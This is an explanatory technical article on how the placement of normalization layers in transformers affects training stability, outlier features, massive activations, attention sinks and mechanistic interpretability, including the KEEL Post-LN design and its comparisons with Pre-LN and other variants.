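# How normalization placement shapes transformer internals and interpretability

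## Normalization layers, the residual stream and how outliers are measured

A normalization layer rescales a vector inside a neural network to a standard size. Transformers, the architecture behind almost all current large language models, usually have two or more normalization layers in each transformer layer and another just before the output. These layers hold very few of a model's parameters, but their position affects how stably a large model trains and the values inside the trained model, a few of which can grow to ten thousand times the typical size. Normalization also makes it harder for researchers to trace how a model arrives at its outputs, because it makes parts of the computation depend on each other when researchers would rather study them separately.

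### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector of d numbers, called the embedding, for each token. The width of the model is d (1,600 in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in Llama-3-8B), and each of the d positions is a channel. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries for each token from the first layer to the last. In most designs, every layer adds a vector to the residual stream.

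Each layer has two modules that do the adding, and a module together with its addition forms a sublayer. The attention module moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, scaled down by a constant, is an attention logit. A softmax turns the logits of one query into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) write this as

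$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Many such heads run side by side in one layer, and in models that generate text a mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The feed-forward module, or MLP, then treats every token separately: one matrix maps the vector to a larger number of entries, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to d channels.

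After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, an output logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

In the most common design nothing ever overwrites the stream, so its value after L layers is a plain sum of the embedding $h_0$, the attention outputs $a_l$ and the feed-forward outputs $m_l$:

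$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l .$$

Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that the norm of this sum grows as terms accumulate. This growth is the practical reason for rescaling the vector before a sublayer uses it.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced LayerNorm in 2016. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$, one of each per channel:

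$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{j}x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in 2019, leaves out the mean subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square instead:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}x_j^2}.$$

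With every gain at one and every bias at zero, RMSNorm divides the four-channel vector (3, 1, −1, 1) by its root mean square. The squares add up to 12 and their mean is 3, so the root mean square is about 1.73 and the output is about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is 1, leaving (2, 0, −2, 0). It then divides by the standard deviation, about 1.41, to give about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0).

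Geometry explains why the two results look quite different. Subtracting the mean from every entry removes the component of the vector along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). In the example, that component is (1, 1, 1, 1), and what remains is perpendicular to it. The division then sets the length to $\sqrt d$, here 2. Before the gain and bias are applied, every LayerNorm output therefore lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ inside the subspace perpendicular to the all-ones vector. RMSNorm only rescales the vector, so its outputs also have length $\sqrt d$ but can point in any direction.

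Neither step is reversible from the output alone. The mean and the standard deviation differ from one vector to the next, while the gain and bias are the same for all vectors, so, as Gupta and colleagues stress, training cannot set them to put the lost information back. (Batch normalization, an older method that takes its statistics per channel over many examples, does allow this.)

Mean subtraction removes a large part of the example vector, which makes an angle of about 55° with the all-ones vector, but it would remove very little from the vectors in most trained models that Gupta and colleagues tested. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured this angle before and after each normalization layer. Five of the models use LayerNorm (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-J 6B and two sizes of Pythia) and two use RMSNorm (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). In every model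 except GPT-2 XL, the average angle before normalization was 90°, with a very small spread. To find out whether training produces this angle, they also trained pairs of GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, identical except that one used LayerNorm and the other RMSNorm. In the 1-billion-parameter pair, the average angle was near 90° at every checkpoint they examined.

They conclude that mean subtraction is redundant, but they measured angles, not loss. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any fixed direction should average about 90° from the vectors, and their controls found the same average angle between two arbitrarily chosen vectors. It is more accurate to say that the all-ones direction is not special in most trained models, and that removing it changes a vector about as little as removing any other direction. At 89°, the subtraction shortens a vector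 by less than 0.02 percent. The angles were averaged over a million tokens, so a few positions could still be exceptions.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, describe RMSNorm as performing as well as LayerNorm in transformers. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including those in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while many vision and image-generating models still use LayerNorm.

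### Where the norm sits

In what follows, the position of the norm matters more than its formula. In the table below, F is an attention or feed-forward module, x is the residual stream and Norm is either kind of norm. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the three ways of updating the stream shown in the first three rows. QK-norm, in the last row, changes the attention logits and can be combined with any of the three.

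| Design | Equation | What the norm acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | x ← Norm(x + F(x)) | The stream itself, after each addition |
| Pre-LN | x ← x + F(Norm(x)) | The copy of the stream that the module receives |
| Peri-LN (sandwich norm) | x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | That copy, and also the module's output |
| QK-norm | logit = Norm(q) · Norm(k) / √d_k | Each query and key inside attention |

Post-LN is the layout of the original 2017 transformer, which most developers later gave up because it makes deep models hard to train. Of the three designs, it is the only one in which the plain sum above fails, because every normalization rescales the whole stream, including what earlier layers contributed. In Pre-LN, no normalization acts on the stream itself between the embedding and a final norm before the unembedding. Peri-LN also keeps the sum, but controls the size of each term added to it.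 Kim and colleagues' version also normalizes the embedding before the first layer.

In the RMSNorm form of QK-norm, each head divides its query and key by their respective root mean squares. Common implementations compute a separate divisor for every token and head, but all heads share one learned gain vector for queries and another for keys (*QK-Normed MLA*, 2026).

The names for norm placement can be misleading. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, lists "pre-norm and post-norm with RMSNorm" along with QK-norm. "Post-norm" here means a norm on the module's output, so the design is Peri-LN, not Post-LN. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), which compares the Gemma generations, supports this reading by classing Gemma 1 as Pre-LN and Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as sandwich norm. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a 400-billion-parameter model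 from the American company Arcee, avoids the ambiguity by giving the equation. Arcee initializes the gain of the output norm at $1/\sqrt L$, where L is the number of layers, so each module in a deep model at first adds only a little to the stream.

The table below shows where six open-weight models place their normalization layers. The rows for Gemma 4 and Trinity Large are based on the developers' own reports. The other rows are based on *Algebraic Dead Directions* and *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue that Raschka keeps up to date.

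| Model | Released | Placement | Norm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Peri-LN | RMSNorm | *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* |
| Arcee Trinity Large | January 2026 | Peri-LN | RMSNorm | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | Pre-LN | RMSNorm | *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Peri-LN | RMSNorm | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
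| Aleph Alpha's German-English reasoning model | October 2026 | Peri-LN | RMSNorm | Raschka |
| Domyn Edge | October 2026 | Peri-LN | RMSNorm | Raschka |

The table covers only six models and over-represents releases whose documentation mentions an unusual placement, so it probably understates how common pre-LN is. Gemma 4, Trinity Large, the Aleph Alpha model and Domyn Edge also use QK-norm, though Domyn Edge learns a gain for the keys only.

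Two of the best-known Chinese models don't fit well in such a table because their developers changed the residual stream itself. DeepSeek-V4 gives each token several parallel stream vectors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how learned weights combine these vectors into one input for each module, a second set of weights distributes the module's output back across them, and a matrix remixes them between layers. The developers constrain each row and column of this matrix to sum to one, which prevents the remixing from amplifying the signal. DeepSeek-V4 also applies RMSNorm to each query head and to the compressed entries that serve as both keys and values.

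Moonshot's Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a learned query weighs up to nine vectors for each module's input: the embedding, a summary of each completed block, and the running total of the current block. In both models, a module's input is a learned mixture instead of the plain running sum.

### Outlier features and massive activations

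A trained transformer has two kinds of activations that are far larger than the rest, and they are easy to confuse. An outlier feature is a channel whose values are large across many tokens, while a massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a fixed channel at very few tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the second kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition of a massive activation is a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the same hidden state. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and inspected the residual stream after a middle layer. At most four of roughly 40,000 values were massive, and the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The massive values occurred only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B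 they occurred only at the first token. Massive values appear abruptly rather than building up over the depth of the network; in the LLaMA2 models, they appear after a single early layer.

Under an earlier criterion from Dettmers and colleagues, a channel is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25 percent of the layers and at more than 6 percent of the tokens, on more than 90 out of 100 sequences. By this criterion, LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25. None of these channels held massive activations.

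Engineers care about both because of quantization, the practice of storing numbers in few bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If these are spaced evenly from −2,622 to 2,622, each step is about 20, and every value smaller than 10 in magnitude rounds to zero. In the LLaMA2-7B example, that would be well over 99 percent of the values. Practical schemes are less crude, but they have to work around the same problem.

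A fixed threshold such as 6.0 is awkward for comparing architectures, since multiplying the whole stream by two would create new outlier features without changing anything of substance. He and colleagues therefore use a measure that does not depend on scale. For each channel j they compute the root mean square $s_j$ of its values over all tokens, and then take the kurtosis of these d numbers:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

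With four channels of equal size, (1, 1, 1, 1), the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the kurtosis is 1, its minimum. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the mean fourth power is 2,500.75 and the mean square is 25.75, so the kurtosis is 2,500.75 / 25.75², or about 3.8. The maximum is the number of channels, here 4, and the kurtosis approaches it as one channel comes to dominate the others. In a model with 4,096 channels, values in the hundreds or thousands are therefore possible. He and colleagues also report a max-median ratio, which is the largest magnitude in a token's vector divided by the median magnitude, usually averaged over tokens. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit.

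However, high kurtosis can come either from a channel that is large throughout the text or from a single extreme value at the first token. A value of 2,622 at one token in a 1,000-token text raises the root mean square of its channel to about 83, even if the channel is unremarkable everywhere else. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at individual tokens.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations tend to occur together with attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) average the attention weight that the first token receives from all positions in the sequence, separately for each head. A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the percentage of the model's heads that are sink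 heads. In the 64-token sequences they used, a head that spread its attention evenly over all permitted tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07.

On natural text, the sink ratio was 77 percent for GPT-2 XL, 92 percent for LLaMA2-7B, 97 percent for Mistral-7B and 99 percent for LLaMA3-8B. It stayed above 70 percent in all four models on random tokens, so it depends little on the content of the text. When the input was a single token repeated 64 times, the ratio fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. Gu and colleagues prove that this happens because these models encode position only inside the attention scores, so identical tokens have identical stream vectors. All 64 tokens then have massive activations, and the attention spreads across them. GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned position vector to each embedding, kept a ratio of 62 percent.

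The threshold of 0.3 is a convention, as the team acknowledges, and the sink ratio tends to fall as sequences get longer, so two ratios are comparable only if they were measured with the same threshold and sequence length.

### Why a shared divisor hinders interpretation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's outputs by its internal computations: which heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream carry a piece of information, and how later layers use it. The residual stream is a sum, but the final norm divides it by a number that depends on all the terms together, so each module's contribution to an output logit depends on the others. If the unembedding acted on the stream directly, every attention head and MLP would add its own fixed amount to each logit, and researchers could read off those amounts separately. In the earlier example, (3, 1, −1, 1), RMSNorm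 gives 1.73 in the first channel. If a module then adds 6 to the fourth channel only, the root mean square rises from 1.73 to 3.87 and the normalized value in the first channel drops to 0.77. The same thing happens at the input of every sublayer in a Pre-LN model, and outliers make it worse. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 channels, a single value of 2,622 raises the divisor at that token to at least about 41, which shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to less than 0.005 before the gain is applied. Researchers can fold the gain, bias and mean subtraction into neighbouring weight matrices without changing the output, but the divisor differs for every token, so treating it as a constant is an approximation.

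## Post-LN: the original transformer and its revival in KEEL

BERT, a 2018 Google model, has the same Post-LN layout as the original transformer. Post-LN models are difficult to train, but they often beat comparable Pre-LN models when training succeeds. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) introduced KEEL, a Post-LN design that they trained with more than a thousand sublayers at ByteDance. KEEL is based on one of several competing explanations of why the original design fails.

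### Warm-up and the gradient at the last layer

Training changes a model's weights in small steps based on the gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's prediction error) responds to each weight. The learning rate scales these steps. Post-LN transformers need warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises to its maximum over several thousand steps. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a small German-to-English translation model with and without warm-up. The model scored about 34 BLEU with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. With 500 warm-up steps, the model scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001.

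Their explanation is that the gradients near the output are too large at the start. For the second feed-forward matrix W of the last layer, in a model with L layers and width d, they prove these upper bounds:

$$\text{Post-LN: }\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W}\right\|\le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\ln d}\right),\qquad \text{Pre-LN: }\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W}\right\|\le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right).$$

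The factor of $\sqrt L$ comes from the last norm before the output. During backpropagation, a norm multiplies the gradient by roughly $\sqrt d/\|x\|$, where x is its input. The squared length of x averages 3d/2 at any depth in Post-LN but grows in proportion to depth in Pre-LN, so Pre-LN's final norm shrinks the gradient more in deeper models. At 48 layers, the Pre-LN bound is about one-seventh of the Post-LN bound.

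The proof covers only randomly initialized models with uniform attention, and it gives an upper bound that may be far from the true value. But measurements on ordinary models agreed with it. As models got deeper, the last layer's gradient stayed near 1.6 with Post-LN and shrank with Pre-LN. Within a single Post-LN model, the gradient was also smaller in earlier layers.

Pre-LN models reached about the same BLEU score as Post-LN models, sooner and without warm-up. The ninth Pre-LN checkpoint was nearly as good as the fifteenth Post-LN checkpoint. Pre-LN later became the default for large language models, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA.

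### Amplified updates

In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) disputed that unbalanced gradients are the root cause. Translation models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. They found that gradients vanish during backpropagation only in Post-LN decoders. They therefore combined an 18-layer Post-LN encoder with a Pre-LN decoder, which removed the vanishing gradients, but training still diverged. They also noticed that Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales its steps so that all layers receive updates of similar size even when their gradients differ. Extending the warm-up from 8,000 to 32,000 steps didn't fix training for an 18-layer Post-LN model either.

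"Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers" attributes Post-LN's training instability to a heavy dependence on the residual branch, the path through the attention or feed-forward module. It measures this dependence as the module output's share of the variance after the addition, Var[F(x)] / Var[x + F(x)]. In Post-LN, every norm resets the stream to the same variance, so this share is the same at every depth, for example one half. In Pre-LN, the stream's variance keeps growing, so the share of the i-th sublayer is only about 1/i.

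If all weights change slightly at random, the model's output changes in proportion to the sum of these shares. For the 36 sublayers of an 18-layer encoder, the sum is 18 in Post-LN (36 halves) and about 4.2 in Pre-LN (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/36). It grows like N in Post-LN and like log N in Pre-LN. The measured output changes followed these curves closely for random weight changes ($R^2$ = 0.99) and less closely for Adam updates ($R^2$ = 0.75).

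Liu and colleagues then designed Admin, an initialization that scales up the skip path, the route by which x bypasses the module, so that the shares in a Post-LN model start near 1/i. Gradients still vanished in an 18-layer Admin model, but it trained successfully and scored 29.03 BLEU, against 28.38 for Pre-LN. This is good evidence that vanishing gradients alone don't prevent translation models of this depth from training. The result also suggested that Post-LN was worth fixing, as did a grid of 15 optimizer settings on a smaller model. Plain Post-LN diverged in seven of those settings but beat Pre-LN in seven of the other eight.

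### KEEL's account of vanishing gradients

Chen and Wei work on decoder-only language models, which have no encoder, and they return to vanishing gradients as the main problem. Their argument follows the gradient backwards along the skip path. Suppose that x and F(x) both have a root mean square of 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Their sum then has a root mean square of √2, and the norm divides by √2. On the way back it divides the gradient by √2 as well. After L sublayers the factor is

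$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{L}=2^{-L/2},$$

which for 64 sublayers is $2^{-32}$, or about one part in four billion.

KEEL makes two changes. It multiplies the skip path by a constant α, equal to the number of sublayers L, and adds a norm at the input of the module:

$$x\leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big),\qquad \alpha=L.$$

The sum now has a root mean square of about $\sqrt{L^2+1}$. The skip path multiplies the gradient by L, the outer norm divides it by $\sqrt{L^2+1}$, and the product over all sublayers is

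$$\left(\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+1}}\right)^{L}=\left(1+\frac1{L^2}\right)^{-L/2}\approx 1-\frac{1}{2L}.$$

For 64 sublayers this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the model gets deeper. In practice, models with a scaled skip path but no inner norm were less stable than Pre-LN models and ended up worse.

This derivation ignores the gradient that flows back through the module. If F is a random linear map that preserves the size of its input, the path through F carries about as much gradient as the skip path, and together they cancel the division by √2. So $2^{-32}$ does not predict the gradient that reaches the first layer. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own analysis of Post-LN, noting that the product of the norms alone can shrink geometrically but doesn't bound the terms that pass through attention.

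Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, measured both routes together in a 48-layer decoder-only model with 180 million parameters. At a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, the Post-LN version trained normally for 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, it collapsed around step 2,644. The vectors of different tokens became almost identical, and the loss rose to roughly that of a model that ignores context and predicts every token by its overall frequency.

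They describe two stages. In the first, before any training, attention makes tokens more alike because each token receives something close to an average of the tokens before it. The effect is stronger in Post-LN, where attention's share of the stream doesn't decline with depth. When the team subtracted this averaging component from the attention weights, most of the growth in similarity disappeared. In the second, during the collapse, the vectors entering the norms grew, and the combined gradient factor fell below 1 in most of the layers they measured. Gradients in the early layers dropped by orders of magnitude within about ten steps, leaving little signal to make the tokens distinct again. This evidence is better at explaining why a collapsed model doesn't recover than what causes the collapse, because the team doesn't explain what triggers it at a particular step.

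KEEL's stability doesn't settle the dispute, because setting α = L also removes the heavy dependence on the residual branch. At initialization, each module supplies only about 1/(L² + 1) of the variance. Over 64 sublayers, these shares add up to about 0.016, compared with 32 in plain Post-LN under the same assumptions.

### How well KEEL trains

To compare stability, Chen and Wei raised the learning rate steadily towards 0.05 over 5,000 steps and recorded the rate just before training failed. They count each attention or feed-forward sublayer as a layer, so a model with 64 layers by their count has 32 in the usual sense.

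| Design | Highest learning rate, 64 sublayers | Highest learning rate, 512 sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 0.00030 | 0.00028 |
| DeepNorm | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| HybridNorm | 0.00049 | 0.00035 |
| Mix-LN | 0.00086 | 0.00035 |
| Pre-LN | 0.00765 | 0.00467 |
| KEEL | 0.01010 | 0.00631 |

KEEL's limit at 64 sublayers is 34 times that of plain Post-LN but only about a third higher than Pre-LN's, so the quality of the trained models is the more important comparison. The next table gives their average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and Chinese-language questions, after training on 250 billion tokens.

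| Sublayers | Pre-LN | KEEL | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 0.009 for both |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 0.009 for both |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 0.006 for both |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 0.003 for Pre-LN, 0.0045 for KEEL |

At 1,024 sublayers, Pre-LN was unstable at KEEL's learning rate, so part of that gap may come from the learning rate rather than the architecture. A separate experiment with 512 sublayers suggests that the learning rate isn't the whole explanation, since KEEL led by 1.0, 3.3 and 3.2 points at three matched learning rates. KEEL also scored 55.5, against 52.2 for a shallower Pre-LN model with the same 3 billion parameters, 128 sublayers and twice the width.

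Chen and Wei studied depth, and they caution that wider models may need a larger α or other stabilizing measures. They expect smaller gains in models that are wide relative to their depth and advise against KEEL when training data are scarce.

A later test by another team was less favourable to KEEL. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer models (96 sublayers) on 20 tokens per parameter, tuned the learning rate for each design, and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The best of three runs reached 20.32 for KEEL, 24.81 for plain Post-LN and 20.24 for a Pre-LN model that starts with scaled-down output weights, as GPT-2 does. The gap between KEEL and Pre-LN is smaller than the spread between runs of the same design, so the two performed about equally at this depth.

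Trochelmann and colleagues' own Post-LN variant, KiteNorm, reached 19.08. It uses the same relative scaling as KEEL but shrinks the residual branch instead of enlarging the skip path. Each norm has a single learned gain instead of one per channel, and training adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance entering an outer norm exceeds 1. Without that penalty, a 96-layer model diverged late in training at a high learning rate, so a well-chosen starting point doesn't guarantee stability throughout. The team tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

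### Other repairs and hybrids

DeepNorm, from *DeepNet* (2022), is the closest predecessor of KEEL. Like KEEL, it multiplies the skip path by a constant, but it has no inner norm and relies on smaller initial weights in the modules. For a decoder-only model with N layers, *DeepLoop* (2026) gives the constant as $(2N)^{1/4}$ and the factor on the initial weights as $(8N)^{-1/4}$. With 64 sublayers (N = 32), the constant is about 2.8 and the factor is 0.25, while KEEL's α is 64. Chen and Wei argue that the benefit of special initial weights fades as training moves the weights away from them.

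Mix-LN uses Post-LN in the early layers and Pre-LN in the rest. Li, Yin and Liu (2024) found that it worked best with Post-LN in a quarter of the layers. At 1 billion parameters, its perplexity was 18.18, against 18.65 for Pre-LN, while plain Post-LN and DeepNorm both diverged. At 7 billion parameters, they had to reduce the Post-LN share to about 6 percent to keep training stable. In Trochelmann and colleagues' 48-layer comparison, Mix-LN was clearly worse than Pre-LN (22.01 against 20.24), so its advantage seems to depend on the training setup.

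SpanNorm changes where the second skip path begins. In each layer, attention works as in Post-LN and produces y = Norm(x + Attention(x)). The layer then adds the feed-forward output to the original x instead of y, giving Norm(x + MLP(y)). The most direct route through a layer therefore passes through one norm instead of two. *SpanNorm* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with Mix-LN and HybridNorm. It describes HybridNorm as normalizing queries, keys and values inside attention while keeping a norm after the residual addition. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent.

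| Design | 5 billion parameters, 64 layers | 6.5 billion parameters, 128 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | training failed | training failed |
| Pre-LN | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| HybridNorm | 65.4 | training failed |
| Mix-LN | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| SpanNorm | 66.6 | 68.4 |

HybridNorm had good results at one depth but failed at 128 layers, which is a reason for caution with all of these designs. The comparison didn't include KEEL.

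### A stream of nearly constant length

With gains of one and biases of zero, every Post-LN norm returns a vector of length $\sqrt d$. Learned gains and biases alter this somewhat, but the length can't build up over the layers as it does in Pre-LN. This also limits extreme values, because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length. In a stream with 4,096 channels, no entry can exceed 64 before the gain and bias are applied. To match the value of 2,622 found in LLaMA2-7B, a Post-LN model without biases would need a gain of at least 41 in that channel. The limit applies only to absolute size, so one entry can still be thousands of times larger than the median.

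BERT has outlier channels connected to the learned parameters of its norms. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) found unusually large LayerNorm gains and biases in a few channels, at the same positions throughout the model. Disabling these weights, a tiny fraction of the total, badly damaged BERT's word prediction and its performance on other tasks. In Post-LN the gain acts directly on the stream, so a large gain enlarges its channel for every token, which makes these channels outlier features rather than massive activations.

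Post-LN and Pre-LN models also differ in which layers contribute least. Li and colleagues compared the direction of the residual stream at different depths and removed layers one at a time. In BERT-large, a Post-LN model, the early layers changed the direction least, and removing one of them usually did little harm. Removing the second or third layer slightly improved the score on a question-answering test. In LLaMA2-7B, a Pre-LN model, the deep layers were the dispensable ones. These two models differ in many other ways, but a pair of 130-million-parameter models that differed only in norm placement showed the same contrast.

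### Tracing a contribution through every later norm

The constant length comes at a cost to analysis. Let $f_l$ be the output of the l-th module and $r_l$ the number by which the following norm divides. With RMSNorm and all gains at one, the final stream of a Post-LN model with L sublayers is

$$x_L=\frac{h_0}{r_1r_2\cdots r_L}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{f_l}{r_l\,r_{l+1}\cdots r_L}.$$

This is still a sum over components, but each later norm scales down the earlier contributions again. If every norm divides by √2, a model with 24 sublayers (the depth of the smaller BERT) divides the first module's output by 4,096 and the last module's by only 1.4. Liu and colleagues computed the weight of each module's contribution in a six-layer model and found that each sublayer's output depended most on its own module, both before and after training. That fits the finding that early layers in Post-LN models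 are easier to remove.

Every divisor also depends on all the contributions that came before it. The terms are separate only if a researcher freezes every divisor at its value on one input, whereas direct logit attribution in a Pre-LN model requires freezing only the final norm. Small errors from freezing can compound. If removing a component would change each of 64 divisors by 1 percent in the same direction, the frozen calculation would be off by a factor of about 1.9. Folding the norm's gain into the weights is also harder in Post-LN, because the skip path carries the normalized vector onward and has no weight matrix to absorb the gain. In Pre-LN only the next module reads that vector, so its weight matrices can absorb the gain.

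KEEL solves only part of this problem. Its factor α offsets the repeated division, so at initialization nearly all modules, early and late, enter the final stream with a weight close to 1/L. A researcher still has to freeze the same number of divisors.

Freezing has nevertheless produced useful results on BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of each attention sublayer into contributions from individual tokens, accounting for the skip path and the norm. They found that attention mixes information between tokens less than earlier analyses had assumed, because much of each output vector comes from the token's own previous vector. Attention weights alone therefore exaggerate how much one token affects another.

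## Pre-LN: how Llama-style models produce massive activations

Pre-LN avoids the repeated division that makes Post-LN models hard to train and analyse, but it doesn't limit the size of the residual stream. The stream's norm grows with depth, so later layers change its direction less. In Llama-style models, massive activations also appear at the first token and help produce attention sinks.

### An additive stream

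The final vector of a Pre-LN model is the unweighted sum of the embedding and every module's output, so researchers can estimate a module's direct effect on an output logit by freezing only the final norm.

The sum also helps gradients. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, illustrate this with three linear layers. Without skip paths the output is $W_3W_2W_1x_0$, so if each matrix halves the length of its input, only an eighth of the signal survives. With skip paths the output is

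$$x_3=(I+W_3)(I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,x_0=x_0+\sum_i W_ix_0+\sum_{i>j}W_iW_jx_0+W_3W_2W_1x_0 .$$

Now only the last term shrinks to an eighth of its size. The input $x_0$ passes through unscaled, and the gradient flows back along the same direct path.

However, adding vectors usually makes the sum longer. If an update is perpendicular to the stream, their squared lengths add, so k perpendicular updates of equal length give a stream √k times as long as one update. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same √k growth from a theory of signal propagation. Updates that point partly along the stream make it grow faster. Figliolia and Millidge expect such updates early in training, because each module takes the stream as its input. The stream would stop growing only if updates consistently pointed against it.

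### Why later layers turn the stream less

A Pre-LN module's output doesn't depend on the stream's length, because the module's input is normalized. If the stream were ten times longer, the output would be the same but would turn the stream only about a tenth as far. After k perpendicular updates of equal length, the next one turns the stream by arctan(1/√k), which is 45° after one update, 27° after four and 6° after a hundred. *ResiDual* (2023) similarly proves that if module outputs are independent and random with equal variance, the change in the normalized stream from one layer to the next shrinks as 1/√k. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi team calls this effect dilution and replaced the plain sum in response.

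Later modules could compensate by producing larger outputs, but this would require larger weights. As Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Figliolia and Millidge add that the length of the stream differs between tokens and that the input norm removes this information, so a module can match the length only on average. Consistent with this, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the variance of the stream accumulated with depth, while the variance of individual module outputs grew only moderately, and faster for feed-forward modules than for attention.

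Csordás and colleagues looked for the consequences in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten maths word problems. In the first half of the model, the length of each layer's output was a fairly steady fraction of the stream's length. This fraction dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. When they skipped a single layer in the second half, what later layers computed changed little, although the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an early layer. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, predictions for the tokens that followed barely changed. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

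They also fitted linear maps between the layers of two separately trained Qwen models, one shallow and one deep. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

The growing stream can't be the whole explanation. Under the 1/√k rule, each layer should turn the stream slightly less than the previous one, but in Llama 3.1 70B the turning drops sharply near the middle and rises at the end. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also reports small angles between neighbouring states in most middle layers but angles close to 90° in the first and last layers.

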